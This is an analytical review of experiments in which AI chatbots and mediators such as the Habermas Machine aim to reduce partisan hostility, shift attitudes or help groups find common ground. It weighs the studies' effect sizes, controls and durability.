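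AI conversations can therefore change behaviour, at least when the action takes only a minute. Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue changed attitudes most but increased signing least, though still by 16.2 points. Across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, the effects on attitudes and signing were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05), but with so few versions, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible.

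Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among people who already had. If the same pattern holds for prejudice, a chatbot might make an opponent of immigration a little more sympathetic and get an existing supporter to volunteer. Average feelings and helping would both improve, even though the hostile people behaved as they had before.

People can also sign a petition and still treat others badly. In one of Crabtree and colleagues' example conversations, a former manager says they wouldn't hire a transgender person, and the chatbot responds with religious teachings about human dignity. The survey could measure whether such a person felt warmer toward transgender people afterwards or would support a law against job discrimination, but not whether they would give a transgender applicant a fair chance.

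*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots talked with users who had posted toxic comments. The users were willing to take part, and a carefully designed chatbot could get them to reflect on what they had written. But the quantitative results did not match what the conversations suggested, and the evidence that talking to the chatbot reduced toxic posts was mixed.

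## Chatbots that speak for the opposing party

In synthetic contact, people question a chatbot that speaks as a typical member of another group, whereas deep canvassers tell people about members of a group they may dislike. The approach draws on intergroup contact theory, which holds that meeting members of another group under good conditions reduces prejudice against them. Democrats and Republicans often avoid such meetings, but they may find a chatbot easier to talk to than a person.

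Earlier research cited by Lira Luttges and colleagues found that American partisans exaggerate how extreme the other party's positions are, misjudge who belongs to it, and hold exaggerated views of what its members think of them. If some of their dislike comes from these mistakes, correcting the mistakes should reduce it. Lira Luttges and colleagues tested this and related ideas in five preregistered studies with 3,960 American partisans in total.

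### Talking to an opponent or thinking about death

The first study measured how much people want to avoid talking to the other side. Its 608 participants chose repeatedly between talking about immigration for three minutes and writing about their own death for some number of minutes. A program adjusted that number after each choice to find the point where the two options seemed equally bad. Some participants were offered a conversation with a real member of the opposing party, and others with an AI representing one. Everyone had to go through with their last choice, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

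On average, people found three minutes with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of contemplating death. With the AI, the figure was 5.06 minutes. But the medians were 3.38 minutes for the human and 3.00 for the AI, so the AI made little difference to the typical participant. The averages differ so much mainly because a minority strongly wanted to avoid a human opponent. Chatbots might be most useful for reaching these people, who would be the most likely to turn down a meeting between the parties.

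### What the parties get wrong about each other

In the second study, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans rated six statements about their own environmental values, such as whether they consider the environment when they make decisions. They also guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Each then spent ten minutes asking a chatbot from the other side about environmental policy. The researchers had given the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, a party but no positions. They also put the six statements to the chatbot itself. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

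| | Republicans' values | Democrats' values |
|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| The other party's guess | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| The chatbot's answers | 3.08 | 4.58 |

The average Republican mildly agreed with these statements, but Democrats thought the average Republican rejected them. Republicans' average guess about Democrats was much closer. Some of the Democrats' error may reflect how people describe themselves, since few like to deny being "environmentally responsible". A Democrat thinking of how Republicans vote could reasonably have guessed less agreement.

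Both chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented, yet participants' guesses became more accurate. For Democrats, moving toward the Republican chatbot's position improved their guesses because the chatbot was 0.64 points away from real Republicans, while Democrats' average guess was off by 1.57.

Republicans also improved, even though their average guess was initially off by only 0.19 points and the Democratic chatbot was off by 0.43. Some Republicans guessed much too high and others much too low, so their errors partly canceled in the average. The typical Republican was less accurate than the chatbot, missing by about 0.70 points before the conversation and about 0.54 after it. Among Democrats, the typical miss fell from 1.68 to 1.05. This study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second chance to think about the question.

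A chatbot built from what group members have said might be a better guide. In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) tried this with students in Japan. Three Chinese students discussed how to handle conflicts in an international dormitory, and the researchers gave a chatbot the transcript and the students' self-introductions. The chatbot then represented them in discussions among Japanese students. Two of the Chinese students later checked its 30 replies. One found that 29 matched what the group had said or would have said, and the other found that 28 did. The few errors included mixing up details of the students' lives.

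Other Japanese students read the same material in a document. Both groups improved on most measures, including their attitudes toward Chinese students, and Hata and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. With only 17 participants, the study was too small to detect anything but a very large difference. The interviews suggest a drawback of using a chatbot to represent the other side. Some students who used it said they had left it to the chatbot to present the Chinese students' point of view instead of imagining that view themselves, while several who read the document found it easy to picture the Chinese students as real individuals.

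### Warmth toward Republicans

Among the 500 people in the environmental study, Democrats' warmth toward the other party rose by an average of about 5.1 degrees, from 22.6, and Republicans' rose by 3.5 degrees, from 35.9. Individual changes varied a lot, and slightly less than half of the participants became warmer.

The third study added a control group of Democrats who played the video game Space Invaders instead of talking with an AI. Others talked with a Republican chatbot or chatted with an AI about cats and dogs. Warmth toward Republicans was almost identical in the game and pet groups, so the Republican chatbot had about the same effect compared with either one (*d* = 0.58 and 0.59). This suggests that chatting with an AI does not by itself make Democrats feel warmer toward Republicans.

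Two features of the design make the size of the effect less certain. Only the Republican-chatbot group had to play a neutral policy researcher, and that role may itself have made them more open-minded. The groups were also uneven after exclusions, with 198 people in the Republican-chatbot group and 244 and 237 in the others. The researchers excluded people for things like switching browser tabs during the task, which may have removed more uninterested people from one group than from the others. They hadn't measured warmth beforehand, so they couldn't check whether the remaining groups had started out equally warm.

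The fifth study largely resolves the second concern. It measured warmth among 1,104 Democrats before and after a five-minute conversation. After adjusting for initial warmth, warmth was 9.75 degrees higher after talking to the Republican chatbot than after the pet conversation (*d* = 0.46). Both controlled tests of warmth included only Democrats, so they don't establish that a Democratic chatbot would have the same effect on Republicans.

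### Did correcting misperceptions cause the warmth?

Lira Luttges and colleagues favour this explanation. In the environmental study, people whose guesses became more accurate also tended to become warmer, and people who found the chatbot informative warmed more. But the link between accuracy and warmth was modest among Democrats (*r* = 0.22) and absent among Republicans (*r* = −0.01), although Republicans also became warmer on average.

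The researchers also had a language model rate the content of all 4,012 conversations. The party chatbots differed from the pet chatbots more in how much they contradicted stereotypes than in how friendly they were. This is weak evidence that information caused the effect, because the rating scale nearly guaranteed the result. It gave the lowest score for contradicting stereotypes to any chatbot that represented no social group, and the pet chatbots were designed not to represent one. Among Democrats who talked to the Republican chatbot, the researchers tested whether conversations with more stereotype-breaking content led to more accurate guesses and thereby to more warmth. The result was in that direction but wasn't statistically significant.

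Misperceptions could still matter more than these tests suggest, because the six statements cover only environmental values. In one conversation, a Democrat described traditional values as closed-minded, and the chatbot replied that many Republicans were working to find common ground. A person who believed the chatbot might like Republicans more without changing any guess about their shopping habits. A better test would ask people what they believe about their opponents' character and motives, then randomly vary whether the chatbot corrects those beliefs.

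Discussing politics did little to increase warmth in Santoro and Broockman's conversations between people. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that political topics work better with an AI because nobody is there to judge you. But the partner may not need to be an AI. Combs, Tierney and colleagues found in *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform* that polarization fell when opposing partisans discussed a contentious issue anonymously.

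### Choosing to meet a real opponent

The fourth study tested whether talking with a chatbot makes people more willing to talk with a human. 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talked for five minutes, either about immigration with a chatbot that spoke for the opposing party or with the pet chatbot. They then chose between talking with a real member of the other party for three minutes and writing about their own death for three minutes, and had to do what they chose.

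After talking with the opposing chatbot, 67% of participants chose the human opponent, compared with 61% after a conversation about pets, so the chatbot changed the choice of roughly one person in 17. The odds ratio was 1.33 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.71), so the true effect could be very small. The shift was significant among Republicans but not among Democrats, though the difference between the two parties' shifts was not significant.

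This result is valuable because few of the other experiments on feelings toward groups include a choice with real consequences, but it is less clear what produced it. For this study and the one-week follow-up, the researchers rewrote the party chatbot's instructions so that it would be warm and humorous, acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view, and admit where its own party gets things wrong. The pet chatbot's instructions were to debate and look for weak points in the user's argument. Some people may have chosen the human opponent because they had just had a pleasant conversation instead of an argument, not because they had learned something about the other party. A friendly chatbot that talked about immigration without representing either party would have been a useful control.

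The chatbot in these two studies was also no longer a typical partisan. A Democrat would probably get along better with a Republican who readily admits Republican mistakes than with the average Republican. People who later talk to a real opponent might therefore be disappointed, and the study doesn't report how they felt after those conversations.

### What remained after a week

Of the 1,104 Democrats in the fifth study, 924 rated Republicans again a week later. The preregistered test compared the groups' average warmth, adjusting for each person's starting rating. The difference had fallen from 9.75 degrees to 1.03 (confidence interval −0.41 to 2.47), so the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. Two further analyses, however, found a small remaining effect.

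One analysis replaced each rating with its rank among all participants. Many Democrats rated Republicans at or near zero, so someone who moves from 0 to 5 degrees passes many other people, while someone who moves from 60 to 90 passes few. Ranks therefore give more weight to small changes at the cold end of the scale and less to large changes at the warm end, which add a lot of noise to an average in degrees. On this measure, the group that had talked with the Republican chatbot was 2.4 percentile points higher (*p* = .009), and about 21% of the immediate effect remained.

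Lira Luttges and colleagues used ranks because the crowding violated the assumptions of the original test. With 924 people, that test should still be valid, though it may be less sensitive. They had preregistered a simpler rank test and a separate analysis that adjusted for starting ratings. Combining the two was reasonable, but they hadn't committed to it in advance. The combined test also answers a different question, because a slightly higher rank doesn't show how many degrees of warmth were left.

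The other analysis added 543 people from the third study whom the researchers had also contacted after a week. The combined effect was significant (*d* = 0.12, *p* = .02). But the third study had no starting ratings, so the combined analysis left them out for both studies. Leaving them out roughly doubled the fifth study's estimate, from a *d* of 0.05 to 0.11. The people assigned to the Republican chatbot had probably started out slightly warmer by chance, so the combined estimate includes some of that initial difference.

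Between a tenth and a quarter of the immediate effect remained after a week, depending on the method, and possibly less. The combined analysis found the clearest remaining effect among the more extreme half of partisans (*d* = 0.26), but most tests of whether this group differed from other partisans were not statistically significant.

### An opponent who agrees and an ally who disagrees

Political opponents usually belong to the other party and also disagree with you, so a conversation with one can't show which of the two matters. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) separated them. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each picked a political issue and wrote down their position. They then exchanged up to four messages with a chatbot that stated its party and whether it agreed with them. The researchers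 randomly assigned the chatbot's party and whether it agreed, so each participant talked to an agreeing ally, a disagreeing ally, an agreeing opponent or a disagreeing opponent.

Kim and colleagues expected a conversation to do most when it broke the usual link between party and opinion. The table shows how people felt afterwards compared with those who had talked to an agreeing ally. All the numbers are points on 0–100 scales, and affective polarization is the gap in warmth between the two parties, which averaged 47.5 at the start:

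| Chatbot | Affective polarization | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing opponent | −5.29 | −1.03 | +4.27 |
| Disagreeing ally | −3.12 | −2.28 | +0.86 (not significant) |
| Disagreeing opponent | −3.02 | −0.74 (not significant) | +2.28 |

The agreeing opponent reduced affective polarization the most, mainly by making people feel warmer toward the other party. The disagreeing ally also reduced it, but mainly by making people feel cooler toward their own party. It hardly changed how they felt about their opponents, and it worked mainly on Democrats. The agreeing opponent raised warmth toward the other party in both groups, by 5.7 degrees among Democrats and 2.7 among Republicans.

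The effect of the disagreeing opponent is doubtful. It shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly noticed whether their chatbot agreed with them. Many people hadn't noticed, perhaps because the chatbots were polite. Only 54% of those with a disagreeing ally said that it had mostly disagreed. The researchers had also told the disagreeing chatbots, but not the agreeing ones, to correct the misperception that opponents are more extreme than they are, so some of the effect of disagreement may be due to that correction.

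None of the conversations was on a neutral topic. If talking to an agreeing ally made people fonder of their own party, that accounts for some of the differences in the table, and the other chatbots reduced polarization by less than those differences.

Participants' own positions became neither more moderate nor more extreme on average. The agreeing opponent did reduce the gap they perceived between the parties on the issue, by 9.6 points from a starting average of 49.5. People can therefore grow warmer toward opponents without changing their own views on the issue.

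However, this warmth may not come from better information. The chatbot was randomly assigned to agree, regardless of what most members of its party think about the issue. Unlike Lira Luttges and colleagues, Kim and colleagues didn't compare people's new impression of the other party with its members' real views. Some participants may have dropped an exaggerated idea of their opponents, while others may have learned to expect agreement that doesn't exist. Many seem to have had doubts, because participants on average rated the agreeing opponent as a poor representative of its party. If people felt warmer because of a false impression, we can't infer much about how they would feel if they were better informed.

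At least four weeks later, the researchers sent a second survey that looked like an unrelated study, and 1,627 people answered. Almost every effect had disappeared, except that people who had met a disagreeing ally still thought their own party was 3.9 points further from their position. The 4.27 degrees of extra warmth toward the other party had shrunk to about half a degree, which was far from significant. People who had met an agreeing opponent still saw the other party as 4.6 points closer to them, down from 11.3, but this result was not significant after correcting for testing many outcomes. Impressions of where the parties stand may have lasted somewhat better than the accompanying feelings.

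The conversations also didn't change support for political violence or undemocratic tactics, which was low to begin with, as in the Kirk experiment.

### Moving positions toward the middle

In December 2024, for *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) asked 811 Americans to rate their support for helping Ukraine on a seven-point scale, from stopping all aid to doing whatever it takes for Ukraine to win. Walter excluded people who chose the midpoint, which was to keep aid at its current level. The rest talked with a GPT-4o chatbot for up to six minutes. In the treatment group, the chatbot tried to move participants to the midpoint, using fact-checked arguments suited to the side they had started on.

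People in this group ended up 0.39 scale points closer to the middle than the control group. Most didn't change their answer, so the average reflects larger moves by a minority. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 points. About a month later, 70% of participants answered a survey disguised as a different researcher's study, and the effect was still significant.

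The control chatbot, which Walter calls neutral, was instructed to make people feel validated and leave more confident in their position. This may have kept some people from moving toward the middle. But it doesn't seem to have pushed liberals and conservatives apart, since the gap between them stayed the same in the control group.

Walter also measured participants' warmth toward people with a very different opinion on Ukraine and their belief that such people share their moral values. Neither differed significantly between the groups. The only improvement was in how well participants felt they could understand someone who disagreed with them. Kim and colleagues found nearly the reverse, as feelings changed but positions didn't. This may be because their chatbots spoke for a party, while Walter's argued about aid to Ukraine without trying to show what its supporters or opponents are like.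 Learning that your own position was too strong gives you no particular reason to like people who hold the opposite one.

Walter chose the midpoint as a neutral target, and the chatbot selected arguments to lead people there, but it isn't necessarily the best-informed position either. The experiment therefore shows that AI can bring positions closer together, not that people would converge if they knew all the relevant facts. *Depolarization Through Conversations with AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) also reports two experiments, with 1,035 participants, in which positions became less polarized after chatbots argued against people's most polarized views.

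In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with human persuaders, who could earn a dollar for changing their partner's mind, and with a written list of the same arguments. The list did at least as well as the chatbot, and no two methods differed significantly. In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, by contrast, a conversation clearly worked better than a fact sheet. The immigration chatbot had less to add because its arguments came from a fixed list that the text group could read in full.

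People enjoyed the chatbot more than the list or the human persuaders. After talking to it, they believed slightly more strongly that their opponents shared their moral values, a rise of 2.9 points out of 100. Their warmth toward opponents also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Participants could then share a dollar with someone from the other side of the issue, and they gave an average of between 20 and 25 cents whichever method Walter had used.

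## AI mediators for groups that disagree

A mediator has to work out from the members of a group what they could all accept, whereas Walter's chatbot moved people toward a midpoint that Walter had picked in advance. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether language models can mediate. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, named its system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

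Members of a discussion group send the system their opinions, and it writes them a group statement, a text meant to express what they can all accept. The members never talk to each other. Unlike the chatbots in synthetic contact, the system doesn't speak for an opponent.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The groups usually had five members, all living in the UK. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. Each question took about 15 minutes and went through these steps:

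1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from all the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
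6. The members privately criticize this statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write revised versions. The members rank those too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The cycle could continue, but the experiments stopped after one round of criticism.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers trained the first one on statements that earlier groups had rated highly. For the second, they had people rank statements, split each ranking into pairs, and trained the model to predict which statement in a pair a person would prefer. Given someone's written opinion, it assigns each statement a score *r*, and the scores translate into probabilities:

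probability of preferring A to B = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers A. Of the 5,734 participants, 2,473 supplied training data like this, so roughly half of the total took part in the experiments.

### A small example of the vote

Suppose three people discuss lowering the voting age, and the system has drafted three statements. Anna wants the change, Ben opposes it and Chloe is cautious. The second model predicts these rankings:

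| Statement | Anna | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Lower the voting age to 16 | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
| B: Keep it at 18 | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| C: Try 16 in local elections, then review | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |

Counting only first choices would give a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time:

- C beats A by 2 to 1, because Ben and Chloe prefer it.
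- C beats B by 2 to 1, because Anna and Chloe prefer it.
- B beats A by 2 to 1, because Ben and Chloe prefer it.

C beats both alternatives, so it wins.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose Ben thinks different voting ages for different elections would be the worst option, and so ranks C last. Then A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. The Schulze method deals with such circles by comparing chains of victories, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. Here every victory is 2 to 1, so the result is a tie. In larger groups the margins vary more, which can break the circle.

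The method also prevents near-copies from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has drafted all 16 candidates from the same opinions. But the vote relies on predictions, so if the model misjudges how Ben feels about local trials, a clear win for C can turn into a tie, or a tie into a clear win. The developers acknowledge that the model may misjudge some people more often than others, such as those who write in non-standard English. The members' own vote in step 5 offers some protection, though they can only choose among statements that have won a simulated vote.

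*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session on whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement mostly opposed it but suggested the government invest in ways to raise turnout without coercion, an idea none of the participants had proposed. Four of the five ended up agreeing that the government shouldn't fine people who don't vote. The fifth still disagreed, and had stopped taking part by the time the group revised its statement.

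### Comparison with human mediators

In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators got some training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. For each question, the other members compared one statement from the mediator with one from the Habermas Machine, with no round of criticism. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

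This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and the experiment doesn't show how the machine compares with professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words versus 105), and people tended to rate longer statements more highly. But people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

Another 155 people, who hadn't taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Tessler and colleagues say in their paper's summary that these judges also rated the statements higher for perceived fairness, but in the detailed results the judges saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

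The round of criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the first one about two-thirds of the time. They might have done so just because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements came from a version of the system that hadn't seen the criticisms. Groups still preferred the statements that took their criticisms into account.

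### Agreement within groups

Before and after the session, the researchers also asked people how much they agreed with a position on each issue, such as "Taxes are too high". They calculated group agreement as the gap between the share of the group on one side and the share on the other. If four members agree and one disagrees, group agreement is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points.

Group agreement rose by about eight points on average across the three main experiments, which had 1,692 participants. When one person in a group of five switches from the minority to the majority, agreement rises by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Most people reported no change, but in 30% of cases participants said their view had moved closer to the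 group's.

To test whether reading other people's opinions was enough to produce this convergence, the researchers had another 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without any group statement. Group agreement didn't rise (it fell by half a point, which chance could easily explain), and the difference from the main experiments was statistically significant.

This control group also skipped the round of criticism, so its members spent less effort on each issue. That probably doesn't explain the difference, because the groups with human mediators also skipped that round, and *Habermas Machine* reports that human mediators raised agreement about as much as the machine did. Writing a good common statement seems to be the important step, whether a person or an AI does it. The machine's practical advantage is that it takes seconds rather than the several minutes a person takes, and it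 could in principle handle far more opinions.

Some people may have moved toward the group because a statement presented as the group's opinion showed them what the others thought. People wrote and voted in private, which should reduce the pressure to conform but doesn't remove it. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people shifted further toward the majority after seeing more statements that favored its view. This is evidence against a simple effect of repetition, but one statement could be enough to show someone they are in the minority.

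### How much weight minorities get

A system that maximizes approval might just repeat the majority's opinion. To test this, the researchers used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then used those numbers to place the text on a scale from clear disagreement to clear agreement with the position under discussion. They treated each group statement as a weighted average of the majority's and the minority's opinions and estimated the weights.

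Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the round of criticism, their weight rose to 0.36. If the majority is at +1 on the line and the minority at −1, the first statement is at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 and the revised one is at 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, somewhat closer to the middle.

This method can show that a statement takes a moderate position, but not that it gives the minority's reasons. A statement with a hedge in every sentence might score near the middle without including anything the minority cares about.

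The statements gave dissenters more than their proportional share of influence, but people's own views shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online research platform. For a more representative test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for citizens' assemblies. The 200 participants in this test matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions.

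Group agreement rose about as much as in the earlier experiments. Because all the groups had the same questions, the researchers could also look for shifts across the whole assembly, and found some evidence of them on five issues:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
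| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler said in a talk, reported in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), that the most entrenched issues had remained largely unaffected.

These analyses were exploratory, and the assembly had no control group, so some of the shifts might have happened if people had only spent an hour writing about the issues. The researchers checked whether groups moved in the direction the machine's statements leaned and found no significant link. The estimate was in that direction (*p* = 0.15), so slanted statements could still have a small effect.

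The assembly also had no expert testimony, which a normal citizens' assembly includes, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group shares a mistaken belief about asylum seekers, the statement may well repeat it. So participants weren't necessarily better informed, even though they had more arguments to consider.

### Agreement without goodwill

Tessler and colleagues measured how strongly people endorsed a statement, how good they thought it was, and where they stood on the issue. None of these measures shows how participants felt about other people. Divorced parents can agree on who has the children at Christmas and still detest each other, and close friends can disagree about an issue for decades.

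People can endorse a text without agreeing with all of it. In the philosophy of language, common ground consists of claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they privately believe them. The researchers note that participants may have endorsed a statement, including one that lists points on which the group still disagrees, because they thought it came from a fair process.

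Participants didn't rate how warmly they felt toward the other members or how much they trusted them. Tessler and colleagues also don't report a later survey, so it is unknown whether the convergence on the issues lasted. In questionnaires after the discussions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and liked the process. This might make some of them less hostile, especially if they had imagined their opponents' reasons to be worse than they were, though people can also understand an opponent's view better and like it less.

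The design gives participants little chance to develop goodwill toward each other. In the main experiments, people read a statement that blended everyone's opinions, but never met those who held them. Someone could like the statement and still know nothing about the person who disagreed with them most. Closer positions also may not lead to warmer feelings, since the two changed separately in the experiments by Walter and by Kim and colleagues.

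Researchers could test this with little extra work by having participants rate on a feeling thermometer how warmly they feel toward the other members and toward people on the other side in general. They could take these ratings before the session, right after it and a month later, and compare groups that only exchanged texts through the machine with groups that also met.

### Objections to the Habermas Machine

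Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, focuses his criticism on the missing measurements in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He asks whether participants came to respect the people they had disagreed with, or whether the AI had just found compromise wording that left the underlying tensions in place, creating an "illusion of consensus". He also argues that isolated people sending texts to a machine aren't deliberating. In his view, the friction of talking to each other helps people understand each other's values, so a system that removes it also removes much of the benefit.

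The developers concede much of this. Tessler called the method "minimally deliberative" at the talk that The GovLab describes, and the team later acknowledged that the method may do little to build trust, empathy and reciprocity. They respond that people may be more honest when nobody is there to judge them. They add that resolving a conflict may depend on trust, while a committee may only need a text it can adopt. They leave open whether a group can carry out a policy it agrees on if its members don't trust each other.

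That is a reasonable defence of the system as a tool for drafting, but it doesn't answer Sætra's question about respect. The developers also cite encouraging results from an online platform at Stanford, where groups with an automated moderator gave about the same ratings as groups with a human moderator, including on whether they had "learned a lot about people very different from me". People in those groups talked to each other, though, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when people don't.

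Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different problem in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suspect that participants trusted the machine partly because it seemed objective, without understanding the choices its designers had made. One of these choices is the voting rule, and Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes their point that different rules can produce very different results from the same inputs. For example, a rule designed to satisfy the unhappiest member may produce a statement that most of the group finds bland.

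Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, so Cohen and Kugelberg's suspicion is plausible. The developers present the voting rule as an advantage because anyone can inspect and adjust it, for instance to give minorities more influence. But someone still has to choose the setting, and a participant who sees only the winning statement can't tell how another setting would have changed it.

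Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik made a broader objection in *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), published in the same issue of *Science*. Ball's *Can science save democracy* quotes them as saying that preventing democratic erosion requires as much attention to political institutions, electoral rules and the behaviour of elites as to the public. A more agreeable public might make little difference if politicians still benefit from stoking division. The developers don't dispute that the machine is only one part of a larger process. They also list open questions that this objection makes more pressing, such as whether people would take part in good faith if real political power were at stake. The machine relies on people stating their opinions sincerely, and someone who learned how it works could exaggerate to move the statement closer to their own view.

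### Later experiments and possible uses

More recent studies have mostly tested other uses of AI in group discussions, so they don't replicate the Habermas Machine. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), three-person groups discussed how to allocate money to charities while a language model took part in their live chat. One of the two experiments also included groups without an AI. People in those groups were just as satisfied as people in groups with an AI, and felt about as heard (average ratings of 4.5 and 4.4).

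These ratings don't show whether the AI helped the groups agree. The AI also joined in while people were talking, whereas the Habermas Machine gave people a finished text to accept or reject.

It may matter whether people exchange views with each other. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared individual conversations with six language models to earlier deliberative polls, in which representative groups read balanced material and discuss it together. The polls had narrowed the gap between the parties' average attitudes. The conversations changed many people's views, but the study found no evidence that they narrowed this gap.

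*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) looks at emotions more directly. It compares language models with inexperienced human mediators in a staged dispute between a buyer and a seller who have left each other bad reviews. The two sides can bargain over the reviews and formal apologies, and the study examines whether the mediators can stop anger from escalating. Anger is closer to hostility than agreement on a text is, though people can also calm down because they got what they wanted.

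Plans for wider use tend to reduce contact between people even further. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention is now the bottleneck, since participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This could make it much easier to find out what thousands of people would accept, but they would have even less reason to feel differently about each other because they wouldn't have taken part in the discussion.

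### Rephrasing messages in arguments about guns

AI can also help while two people argue directly. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested this in October 2022 with 1,574 Americans. They paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who didn't and had them chat online. They assigned half of the conversations to a treatment in which one partner got help from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

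When this person was about to send a message, the model sometimes offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point to show that the sender had understood it, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third just made the message more polite. The person could send one of these, edit it or keep the original. People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The rephrased messages were warmer but covered the same topics as the originals.

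Afterwards, both partners rated the conversation, including whether they felt heard and understood. They also answered questions about "democratic reciprocity", meaning respect for political opponents and willingness to listen to them. One item was "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation". These questions measure an attitude toward opponents in general, which is closer to goodwill than anything measured in the Habermas Machine experiments. Still, people can respect opponents' opinions without feeling warm toward them.

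The partners of people who got at least one AI suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in conversations without AI did, and their reciprocity was 2.5 points higher. The effect on reciprocity was about 6 points in conversations long enough for all four planned suggestions, but only 44% of participants were in one. The researchers compared these participants with people in equally long control conversations, which is fair only if the suggestions didn't influence who stayed. Their test supported this assumption.

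The people who got the suggestions didn't enjoy the conversation more, but their reciprocity rose nearly as much as their partners'. This may be because writing respectfully to an opponent makes people feel more respectful, or because their partners replied more kindly, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Neither partner's views on gun policy changed more than in the control conversations. Argyle and colleagues consider this reassuring because it suggests that AI can improve a conversation without pushing people toward a position. The result is also further evidence that respect can grow without agreement. But when the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that the gains had lasted.

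Some of the respect may also have rested on a mistaken impression, since a partner who felt understood was partly responding to GPT-3's wording. The senders chose to send those words, and many presumably meant them, but others may have picked the politest option to finish the task.

A tool like this can also sharpen a disagreement if its instructions are different. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), one version of the GPT-4o assistant was instructed to suggest messages that strongly expressed the person's own stance, even if this was divisive.

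### Political comments after ChatGPT's release

Outside experiments, people choose when to use AI in an argument and what to ask it for. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examines how comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The study covers 6.9 million posts and comments by about 334,000 people. To allow for seasonal patterns, it compares the change around that date with the change around the same date a year earlier.

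Wang and colleagues scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on whether its phrases were more common in speeches by Democrats or Republicans in Congress. After the release, liberal-leaning users' comments moved 0.003 points in the liberal direction, and conservative-leaning users' comments moved about as far in the conservative direction. Most comments score very close to zero, so a shift of this size would, according to the researchers, move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

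Over the same period, hostility and toxicity in the comments each fell by roughly 1%. Hostility dropped by about 0.004 from an average of 0.504, and toxicity by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173.

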